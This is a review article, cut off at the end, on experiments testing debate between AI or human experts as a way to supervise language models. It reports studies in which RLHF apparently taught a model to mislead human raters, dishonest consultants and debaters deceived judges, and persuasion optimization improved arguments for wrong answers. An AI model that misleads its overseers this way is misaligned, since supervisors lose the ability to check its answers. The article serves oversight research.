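# Tests of debate as a way to supervise language models, 2022 to 2024

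## What debate is meant to do, and two tests in 2022 that found no benefit

Debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, which aims to supervise AI systems accurately when they know more or can do more than their supervisors. Two equally capable experts, normally two copies of one model, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge who lacks their knowledge or skill reads the exchange and picks an answer. The idea dates from 2018, but the first sizeable tests of whether debate helps a judge find the truth in written argument came between 2022 and 2024, at first with people playing the experts and later with language models.

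Debate is meant to address a problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method developers use to train language models. People rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This rewards what raters believe is good rather than what is good. The difference hardly matters when raters can check an answer. But Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters can't tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

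It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small model to answer questions about long stories, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer. In one version of the experiment, RLHF did not make the model more accurate, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose from 47% to 70%. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that the reward model had no access to the stories. The model being trained received them cut so short that more than 85% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, which left it little to learn except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy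 from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human ratings, and they still accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The case for debate therefore rests more on that incentive than on any measured harm.

### The debate game

As a remedy, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that the rater get help from an agent that benefits from finding faults. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The debate is zero-sum. Developers would train a model through self-play, having it debate a copy of itself with the judge's verdict as the reward. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

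Their example is where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, and the judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to consider every destination, or even every argument about these two, because the agents follow one line of dispute until one of them can say nothing more to change the judge's mind.

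Irving and colleagues supported this with an analogy from complexity theory. Suppose the judge can only run a quick check H on a question q and the statements made about it. With a single expert, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) holds", where x is evidence the expert supplies. These questions form the class NP. With two opposed experts, the form becomes "there is an x such that for every reply y there is a further reply z…", continuing for as many turns as the debate allows. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question and both experts play perfectly, the judge can settle every question in the much larger class PSPACE, which contains all problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

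Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many there are below half of it. If her total is false, her count for at least one half of the range must also be false. Bob points to that half, and Alice has to split it again. Each round halves the disputed range, until they disagree about a single number and the judge tests whether it is prime. With some addition and that one test, the judge catches a lie about a count that nobody could have verified directly.

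The theorem assumes perfect players and a judge whose final check never fails. When people judge debates in ordinary language, the method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated this as an empirical question and gave reasons it might be false, including that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already like its conclusion. Debates about physics problems that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran in 2020 revealed another reason. As Michael and colleagues describe them, a dishonest debater could build a long argument from many small pieces, so that both sides knew it was wrong but neither could say with confidence which piece contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

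The 2018 paper contained one machine experiment, in which an image classifier acted as judge and had to identify a handwritten digit from only a few of its pixels. With six pixels picked at random, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the six, it sided with the honest one on 88.9% of images. That is encouraging, but these agents could mislead only by choosing which real pixels to show, whereas a debater using words can also make things up.

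### Stories, judges and consultants

In 2018 few systems could out-argue a person about anything, so Irving and colleagues suggested that experiments replace an expert who "thinks better" with one who "knows more". Later researchers call this information asymmetry, meaning that the experts can read a source text that the judge cannot.

The usual source of questions is QuALITY, a multiple-choice set that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built from texts of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), most of them old science fiction stories. Hired writers read a whole text and wrote questions with four answer options. Other people then tried each question with only 45 seconds to search the text, while a separate group read everything at their own pace. The hard subset, which is half of the 6,737 questions, contains those that most of the hurried readers got wrong and the unhurried readers got right.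 A majority vote of new readers with the full text was 93.5% accurate overall and 89.1% accurate on the hard subset. Careful readers therefore mostly agree on the answers, while skimmers tend to miss them. Since most of the stories are obscure, a human judge is unlikely to know the answers beforehand.

For debate, experimenters keep the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assign one to each side. In the original game, both agents chose their own answers and could choose the same one. Assigning the answers guarantees that exactly one side is right, so judge accuracy (the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer) has a clear meaning, and random guessing would score 50%.

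That figure needs baselines for comparison. One is direct answering, in which the judge gets no help from any expert. The other is consultancy, introduced by Michael and colleagues, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time, and the judge may ask questions. They describe it as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, one person deals with a single unreliable expert, but consultancy ensures that the expert tries to deceive in half the cases. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly compares consultancy to everyday use, where a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

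The fixed half makes the scores easy to work out:

accuracy = ½ × (share of honest consultants the judge believes) + ½ × (share of dishonest consultants the judge catches)

If half the consultants are honest, a judge who always believes the consultant gets every honest case right and every dishonest case wrong, and so scores 50%, no better than guessing. A judge who believes 90% of honest consultants and catches 60% of dishonest ones scores 45% + 30% = 75%. The second judge is realistic, since the human consultants Michael and colleagues assigned to lie deceived their judges 40% of the time.

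A fair objection to this baseline is that a model trained with RLHF may be right far more than half the time. If it picks its own answer and is right on 90% of questions, a judge who always believes it scores 90%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak. They prefer an "open" version in which the model argues for whatever it believes. A lead over assigned consultancy is best read as a measure of protection against an expert intent on deceiving, rather than of how much debate would add to a model that is usually right.

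### April 2022: one argument for each side

The first tests on QuALITY came before this design was settled, so the judges could see the text briefly and there was no consultancy condition. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers, who read each passage in full. For each assigned answer, right or wrong, a writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three supporting snippets from the text. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and five times as much if that answer was wrong, because a false case is harder to make. The released dataset contains 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct answers.

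The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had passed a reading test. They had 90 seconds per question and worked in three conditions: the passage alone, the passage with both sides' snippets, or the passage with snippets and arguments. Clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the text. Parrish and colleagues break accuracy down by the kind of wrong answer, and the three conditions rank in the same order for each kind.

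| Why the wrong answer was tempting | Passage | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers fell for it and full readers rated it the best distractor | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers fell for it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers rated it the best distractor | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Judges scored highest when they saw the evidence snippets without the arguments. The snippets raised scores by four to ten points over the passage alone, and adding the arguments lowered them by two to five points.

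Other measurements suggest that many judges made little use of the arguments. The median judge took 54 seconds with snippets alone and 57 seconds with both snippets and arguments, though two arguments could add 1,000 characters of reading. In a survey afterwards, judges who said they had read the snippets were more accurate than those who had not, but judges who said they had read the arguments were no more accurate than the rest. Of the 91 respondents, 21 distrusted the arguments and ignored them, some from the start and others after being misled. Judges also slightly favoured the longer argument, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words, even though right and wrong arguments were about equally long.

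Parrish and colleagues noted that each writer had argued without answering the other side, and that the strength of debate might lie in rebuttal.

### October 2022: adding a rebuttal

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) then tested a second round of arguments, in which a new group of hired writers attacked the existing arguments, again with snippets. To improve the judging, the team put 32 freelancers through a pilot, kept the 16 who performed best, and allowed five minutes per judgment, based on the time that good judges needed to read everything. Judges answered once after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments, on a sliding scale whose midpoint meant "abstain".

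Judges were correct 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Wrong answers rose from about 17% without arguments to about 21% with them, and the rest were abstentions. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers changed the bonuses so that it paid to abstain unless at least 75% sure, judges abstained far more often, and about 13% of answers were wrong with or without arguments. With only 16 judges, the study could have missed an effect of a few points in either direction, but its results don't suggest a benefit.

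Poor writing does not seem to explain the lack of benefit. Team members reread four passages and scored the arguments for quality, and every type averaged above 7 out of 10. At least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly addressed the argument they were attacking. The rereading did reveal a problem with the questions. Some had one plainly true answer, which put the writer defending a wrong answer at a strong disadvantage. Others required interpretation, such as judging the mood of a story, and several raters thought these were open to real debate. A good argument for the "wrong" answer to such a question need not contain any lie to expose.

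### Why the arguments may have added nothing

The baseline in both studies already included much of what a debate is supposed to bring out. The snippets were excerpts that two opposed writers, each with the whole story, had chosen as the best support for their side. A judge who saw both sets had the evidence from a debate without the written arguments. The studies therefore measured what the arguments added to that evidence, and the effect was about zero or slightly negative. In the April study, snippets and arguments together still did one to five points better than the passage alone.

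Judges could also read the passage themselves, an option that a supervisor of a far more knowledgeable system would not have. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges paid little attention to the arguments because they learned too little from them beyond what they could get by skimming the passage. Debate generally helps more when the passage is hidden, which Elasky and colleagues take as a sign that some of its benefit comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of claims.

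A third difference is the length of the exchange, which the researchers fixed in advance at one or two turns. A writer with a false case knew it would face at most one reply, and the judge could not question either side. In the 2023 study, Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judges but let them question the debaters and decide when to stop, and debate beat consultancy. The study changed all of this at once, along with what debate was compared with, so its result cannot show which change mattered.

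An experiment from November 2022 suggests that people reading a QuALITY story under time pressure can be helped. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave participants five minutes per question and a chat assistant that had the story but often made mistakes. Participants averaged 49% on the four-option questions alone and 77% with the assistant. The model alone scored 59%, or 67% with a better prompting method. Only four participants were counted, after the researchers excluded a fifth who read fast enough to score 89% unaided. Still, the gain is far larger than any in the debate studies, and the participants' notes help to explain it. They used the assistant mainly to find quotes, which they then checked against the text. The gain may also be larger because the baseline included no snippets and the assistant was not assigned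 to argue for a wrong answer.

The null results also don't extend to every case without hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a strong language model debated little-known scientific and technological developments in front of non-expert judges. About half of these judges started with a mistaken view of the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no gain. These judges had no passage to skim and no ready-made evidence, so the debate had much more to add than it did in 2022. They also started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished not far above it.

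## Human debaters and human judges: the New York University study of 2023

In 2023, Michael and colleagues reused the QuALITY stories from the 2022 tests but hid them from the judge. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. Skilled people stood in for future AI systems that might argue better than the models of the time. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 took the expert's role in some sessions, always with human judges.

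The questions came from the hard subset of QuALITY. The team kept only those that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that a debater could rarely win with one quote. Judges began with almost no idea of the answer. In 91% of debates, their opening estimate for each option was between 45% and 55%.

### How a session ran

The judge reads the question and the two answers and gives each answer a probability. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B write in turn until the judge decides to stop. A speech can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotes, which are passages the software has confirmed appear word for word in the story. On each turn, the judge gives new probabilities, which the debaters see, and can ask questions or demand evidence. The judge sees the two speeches only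 when both are finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed who they were.

In consultancy, the lone expert gets twice as much space as each debater gets in a debate, so the judge receives the same amount of text and evidence per round under either protocol.

In one debate, the question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The debater with the wrong answer said he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans, and quoted him favouring "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge put 70% on that answer. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov plants an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, and pointed out that it came later in the story. The judge ended 99% sure of the right answer, that Pashkov wanted scapegoats. On the same question, a human consultant arguing for the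 wrong answer misled a different judge. The example illustrates how debate can help, but Michael and colleagues chose it for this contrast, so it isn't evidence of how often debate helps.

Judges competed on a leaderboard for the best average score:

score = log₂(probability on the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

The best possible score is zero. A judge who stops at 90% confidence after two extra rounds scores log₂(0.9) − 0.10, or about −0.25, if right, and log₂(0.1) − 0.10, or about −3.42, if wrong. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1 either way. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting exactly what they believe. The penalty for extra rounds reflects a supervisor's limited time. Without it, a judge could keep going until the debaters had revealed the whole story.

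### Accuracy, length and calibration

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate under debate than under consultancy (p = 0.04, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in 25 if the two protocols were equally good). When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, Michael and colleagues detected no difference between the protocols. They estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy in practice, because some questions were arguable or had a wrong answer marked as correct.

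Human debates were also only 68% as long as consultancies and revealed less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8%. Consultants quoted more per round than the two debaters combined. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants had to rely on quotes because judges had little reason to trust them, whereas a debater's claim gained credibility when the opponent failed to refute it.

The judges' scores were less favorable than their accuracy figures. In three of the four conditions, the average judge would have scored higher by answering 50% and stopping immediately. In the fourth, human debate, the average judge beat that strategy by only 0.11. This is partly because the scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer loses more than six points.

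Calibration error, the typical gap between how confident judges are and how often they are right, was lowest in human debate. Below 90% confidence, judges of human debates tended to be underconfident, while judges of human consultancies were overconfident. Above 90%, judges were overconfident in every condition. Those who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right 88% of the time. Such overconfidence matters because a supervisor is most likely to act on a confident verdict without checking further.

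### Why GPT-4 made a poor liar

Judges caught 87% of the GPT-4 consultants assigned to the wrong answer, but only 60% of the human ones. GPT-4 argued badly for false answers, and Michael and colleagues think its training to be helpful and honest may be partly responsible. In feedback sessions, judges shared ways to expose it, such as asking for a summary of the whole story or asking about the other answer. Its replies often revealed that it was defending the wrong answer. Judges also learned to distrust speeches with few quotes, or with quotes barely related to the argument.

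Judges did worse when GPT-4 defended the right answer, reaching only 74% accuracy. A badly told lie strongly suggested that the consultant was dishonest, but when judges found no lie, they could not tell whether the consultant was honest or had not yet told a lie they could detect. GPT-4 was also weak in debate. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for humans.

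The GPT-4 result is therefore weak evidence against debate, because an opponent adds little when the judge can expose a consultant arguing for the wrong answer by asking for a plot summary. Michael and colleagues also see a trend across the four conditions, in which debate gets better and consultancy gets worse as the experts become more skilled, from GPT-4 to people. The figures fit this trend, but neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from either human condition. People and GPT-4 also differ in ways other than skill, including whether they have been trained not to deceive.

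### Where the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues labelled every human session that ended in a wrong verdict with one or more causes. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so one session changes a figure by about four percentage points.

In 13 of the 25 consultancies (52%), the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent is supposed to prevent this failure, which would probably get worse with a more skilful liar or a larger body of evidence. The mistakes in debates looked easier to fix. In 11 of the 24 (46%), the honest debater did not present important evidence when it was needed, and in nine the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. In eight, the judge stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody could answer the judge's latest reasoning. A rule requiring one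 more round in such cases would be easy to add.

Better debaters would make fewer mistakes when arguing the honest side, but they would also argue the dishonest side better. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies, in which case the judges' 84% accuracy is partly due to weak lying. They saw little sign of the obfuscated arguments that caused problems in the physics debates of 2020, and tagged only one of the 24 debates that judges got wrong as hard to follow. Obfuscation may be less of a problem with questions about a story, because a debater can often answer a false claim with a quote, while a flaw in a long chain of reasoning is harder to point to.

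### How firm the ten-point gap is

The team ran the four conditions over different periods. Debates ran from February to August 2023, but consultancy began only in June and GPT-4 joined in July, while participants joined and left. By June many judges were practised at debates and new to consultancy, which could have widened the gap between the two, but their general experience with the stories and the scoring could equally have narrowed it. After the team adjusted for who was judging, the difference remained significant, but only just (p = 0.0487). Two more wrong verdicts in the debates would have raised the p-value of even the original, unadjusted test above the usual threshold of 0.05. Six of the 19 participants were also co-authors and knew what the study was testing.

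*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gives the result some support from outside the original group of debaters. It reports that human judges again did better with debate than with consultancy when language models argued over hidden texts. But Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, still listed the single domain as a caveat. A further limit is that judges of real disputes often have a stake in the answer or a prior opinion about it, while nobody has either about the motives of a fictional spy.

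### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a divisive subject, COVID-19. They selected 68 judges from a survey of 650 Americans. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite both reliable and misleading web sources. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence level before and after three rounds. Each protocol had 448 sessions.

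| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. Its lead over consultancy was 15 points among mainstream judges and under five among sceptics, and the smaller lead was not statistically significant. The leads differed mostly because consultancy made mainstream judges worse. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when a consultant argued against it. Debate also improved judges' confidence estimates, while consultancy made them worse than if the judges had put 50% on every claim.

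The debate judges were more practised and more carefully selected than the consultancy judges, which weakens the comparison. The debates came after the consultancies, and Rahman and colleagues kept only 51 of the 68 judges for them, chosen for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. Their starting accuracy was only slightly higher, but people chosen for thoughtfulness may also learn more from an argument. The comparison is also weaker evidence about correcting a strong bias, because sceptics began almost as accurate as everyone else. Their general views evidently had not misled them much about these particular claims.

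AI judges did at least as well as people. Plain GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy after debates, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.7%. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the human judges, it reached 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew those details. Debate beat consultancy for every type of judge, by 19 points for Qwen.

### Unfamiliar science, and weaker AI judges

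Carro and colleagues, whose study appeared in October 2026, chose little-known topics so that people's beliefs about them would be weak. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments, including fusion power and supersonic aircraft. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed tends to accept that the United States only researched them in the 1970s, when it actually banned supersonic passenger flights. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds of up to 100 words a side. Each participant judged only one session, which rules out the practice effects of the earlier studies.

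Accuracy among the 92 debate judges rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). About 21% switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. Among the 80 consultancy judges, switches in the two directions nearly cancelled out and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose by 16 points, compared with ten for debate. The debate group started with lower accuracy and so had more room to improve. The nine-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance in groups of this size, so the imbalance in switching is better evidence for debate.

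Carro and colleagues then gave the same debates to eight AI judges, all of which they considered weaker than the debaters.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
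| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The larger models had probably seen most of the facts in training, so the debates gave them little new information. The small models' problem was a strong bias toward whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side argued first and 42.4% when it argued second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%.

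Instructing models to hold a mistaken view produced no consistent pattern either. Under this instruction, accuracy after debates rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2. The prompt told judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so these shifts may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions more than how it responds to evidence.

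Debate also did not beat consultancy for Claude Sonnet 4, the only AI judge that Carro and colleagues tested with both in their 2026 study. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, debate beat consultancy with every AI judge. One likely reason for the difference is that the debaters in the COVID-19 study had sources that the judge could not see, so an opponent could present evidence that a lone consultant left out. The debaters in the 2026 study had no such sources, and the AI judges already had much of the information that the debaters could offer.

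## Language models as debaters: the effect of persuasion and training

When GPT-4 played the experts in the 2023 study, debate had no advantage over consultancy. A few months later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate again with only language models as debaters, and took steps to make them argue better. They also measured how a judge's accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive. This matters for training because a model that learns to win debates learns to persuade, whether or not it is right.

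### Three rounds over a hidden story

The questions again came from the hard subset of QuALITY, and the judge could not see the story. Debates lasted three rounds, and in each round the two debaters wrote at the same time, having read only the earlier rounds. A debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words under either protocol. Without such limits, AI judges tended to favour the longer argument even when it was worse. Debaters and consultants could again use verified quotes, and judges were told to trust no other quotes.

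Khan and colleagues strengthened the debaters without retraining them. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N versions of an argument, and a second model, which like the judge has not seen the story, picks the version it rates most persuasive. In critique and refinement, another model writes several criticisms of a draft, the second model picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises the draft in response. Best-of-N worked better. In the main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of every argument and also served as the AI judge.

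| Judge | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Without help, the AI judge scored 48%, no better than guessing, so it evidently had not memorised the stories. With the full text it scored 92.5%, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between the two scores. Carro and colleagues think the low unaided score explains why AI judges gained so much here and so little in their own 2026 study, where the judges already knew most of the facts.

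For the human study, the researchers recruited 30 people and kept the 21 who did best on agreement with one another and quality of explanations. They did not select for accuracy because a real supervisor would have no answer key. The final test covered 47 questions and collected 953 of the project's 6,476 judgments. The 60% figure for direct answering comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so it is only roughly comparable with the other two figures. Debate led consultancy by ten points, the same as in the 2023 study, but this study used different judges and had models do the arguing.

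Each protocol had one version in which human judges could ask questions after each round and another in which they read a finished transcript. Human judges of debates were equally accurate in both versions, and AI judges did slightly worse when a model asked the debaters questions. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. The results also make it less likely that questioning explains why debate worked in 2023 after failing in 2022.

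Human judges of these debates tended to be underconfident. When the researchers discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the finished debates remained, and judges were right on 94% of those. This underconfidence looks safer than the overconfidence of the most certain judges in 2023, although the new scale stopped at 95%, so judges could not make the most extreme mistakes. The causes of wrong verdicts had changed little. In 67% of the misjudged debates, the honest debater had chosen its quotes poorly, and in 74% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

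### Do more persuasive debaters help the truth?

Khan and colleagues defined persuasiveness as how often a debater wins when it has to defend each answer in turn. Nobody needs to know the right answer to measure this. They held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with varying amounts of best-of-N and refinement, and converted the results into Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, then

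chance that debater 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

If the two sides have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning. If the side arguing for the truth is rated 200 points higher, the exponent is −0.5 and the power of ten is about 0.32, so that side's chance of winning is 1/1.32, or about 76%.

Each debater had one rating for its debates on the correct side and another for its debates on the incorrect side. Debaters were more persuasive on the correct side, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge is right exactly when the correct side wins, so the judge should become more accurate as the correct side's advantage grows. On 400 other questions, judge accuracy did rise with the debaters' rating. The pattern also held with two other models as judges.

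More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made judges less accurate. As N increased, consultants became more convincing mainly when they argued for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers and poorly for wrong ones, so selecting for persuasiveness may mainly improve arguments for wrong answers, by letting the models explore deceptive approaches. If these trends continued, training a model to persuade would make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable as the model improved.

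The tournament results can't show that persuasiveness itself caused the gain in accuracy. The underlying model best predicted a debater's rating, and stronger models differ in many ways. They used longer quotes and a higher share of genuine ones, while weaker debaters sometimes invented quotes. Some of the gain may therefore come from finding better evidence, which would be encouraging for debate but would be weaker evidence about persuasion in general. Ratings from AI judges also predicted human verdicts only loosely. In a further 519 human judgments, two lower-rated debaters led to lower accuracy than GPT-4-Turbo had, as expected, but accuracy was about the same for both, even though their ratings differed by 139 points.

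A simpler explanation for the trend among consultants is that the AI judge agreed with them too readily. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that it agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. If half the consultants are honest, a judge that agrees with 90% of them can't score above 60%. Even if it believes every honest consultant, it must also believe 80% of the dishonest ones, which gives ½ × 100% + ½ × 20% = 60%. As agreement approaches 100%, accuracy approaches 50%. Any overly agreeable judge would therefore show part of the decline, and the AI judge's 22-point gap between debate and consultancy probably exaggerates the value of an opponent. The human judges' ten-point gap is a better guide because they were harder to convince.

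### Verified quotes and reluctant liars

The results also depend heavily on the quotes. When Khan and colleagues removed them and left only the arguments, the AI judge became less accurate, because dishonest debaters could lie more easily. The judge was more accurate with the quotes alone than with both quotes and arguments. The April 2022 study had also found that human judges did best with the evidence snippets alone. In both studies, the debaters were useful for selecting evidence, but their arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one.

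Without verified quotes, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct, and a judge who can't see the text could not tell. Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate to need some equivalent of these quotes, such as quotations from trusted sources, experimental data or simulations. It is less clear what the equivalent would be when the dispute is about a long chain of reasoning. Later tests found weaker effects of persuasion on tasks without a hidden text.

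Honesty training may also have made GPT-4 bad at defending wrong answers in 2023. Khan and colleagues saw debaters concede when they had to defend one. Debaters with the correct answer might therefore have had an advantage because their opponents were reluctant to argue well for a wrong one. A deceptive model would not share that reluctance.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied debates on moral dilemmas and contested opinions that have no agreed answer. They asked four models 300 questions, several times and in different wordings, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently across wordings. They treated these answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated with a weaker model as judge, sometimes for the side they had favoured and sometimes against it. They won more often when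 arguing for their earlier answer. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's earlier answer as better, especially in clarity and relevance.

The first result supports the doubt. If debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they would say anyway, the truth has an advantage only where the model already has the right answer, and a model with a consistent false belief might argue for it just as well. The quality ratings make it harder to claim that models write bad arguments for positions they would reject. Neither result shows how a model would argue if its training had rewarded deception. The questions also had no correct answers, so the study could not measure whether judges were misled.

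### From selecting arguments to training debaters

Best-of-N can only choose among arguments that a model already produces, while training can change the arguments themselves, including in ways that would almost never turn up in 16 attempts. In 2023, a team at Anthropic used QuALITY stories to train a version of its Claude 2 model, rewarding it for arguments that convinced a judge model. At the same time, they trained the judge on the correct answers. Each debater gave one argument without seeing the other's. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge trained on the same questions without any arguments stayed at about 67%. The improvement seems to have come from training the judge, because although the debaters won more often as training went on, a given judge was not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters.

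Arnesen and colleagues trained the judge first and kept it unchanged while they trained the debaters. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from earlier studies so that its confidence was more realistic and it agreed less readily with consultants. The debater, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, first learned from transcripts of earlier debates and then practised by self-play. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, the debate continued from both, and the judge's final confidence showed which speech had worked better. Training then made the model more likely to produce that speech. Self-play did not use the correct answers.

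After this training, the model beat its earlier self 82.5% of the time. On 433 new questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the untrained ones (p < 10⁻⁶). Similar training also made consultants more convincing, but it didn't make the judge more accurate. Debate and consultancy differed less here than in the best-of-N experiments, where better consultants made the judge less accurate. This fits the suspicion that an agreeable judge caused some of that loss in accuracy.

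Debaters and consultants learned different habits in training. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. Consultants appeared to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated material from their first. The debaters' win rates with the judge used in training correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with their win rates with GPT-4o, a judge they had never trained against. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned what worked on one judge, while the debaters had learned something more generally convincing.

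### How much comes from seeing both sides

Debate's advantage over consultancy could come simply from the judge hearing a second argument, even if the two experts never answer each other. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by adding two stronger versions of consultancy.

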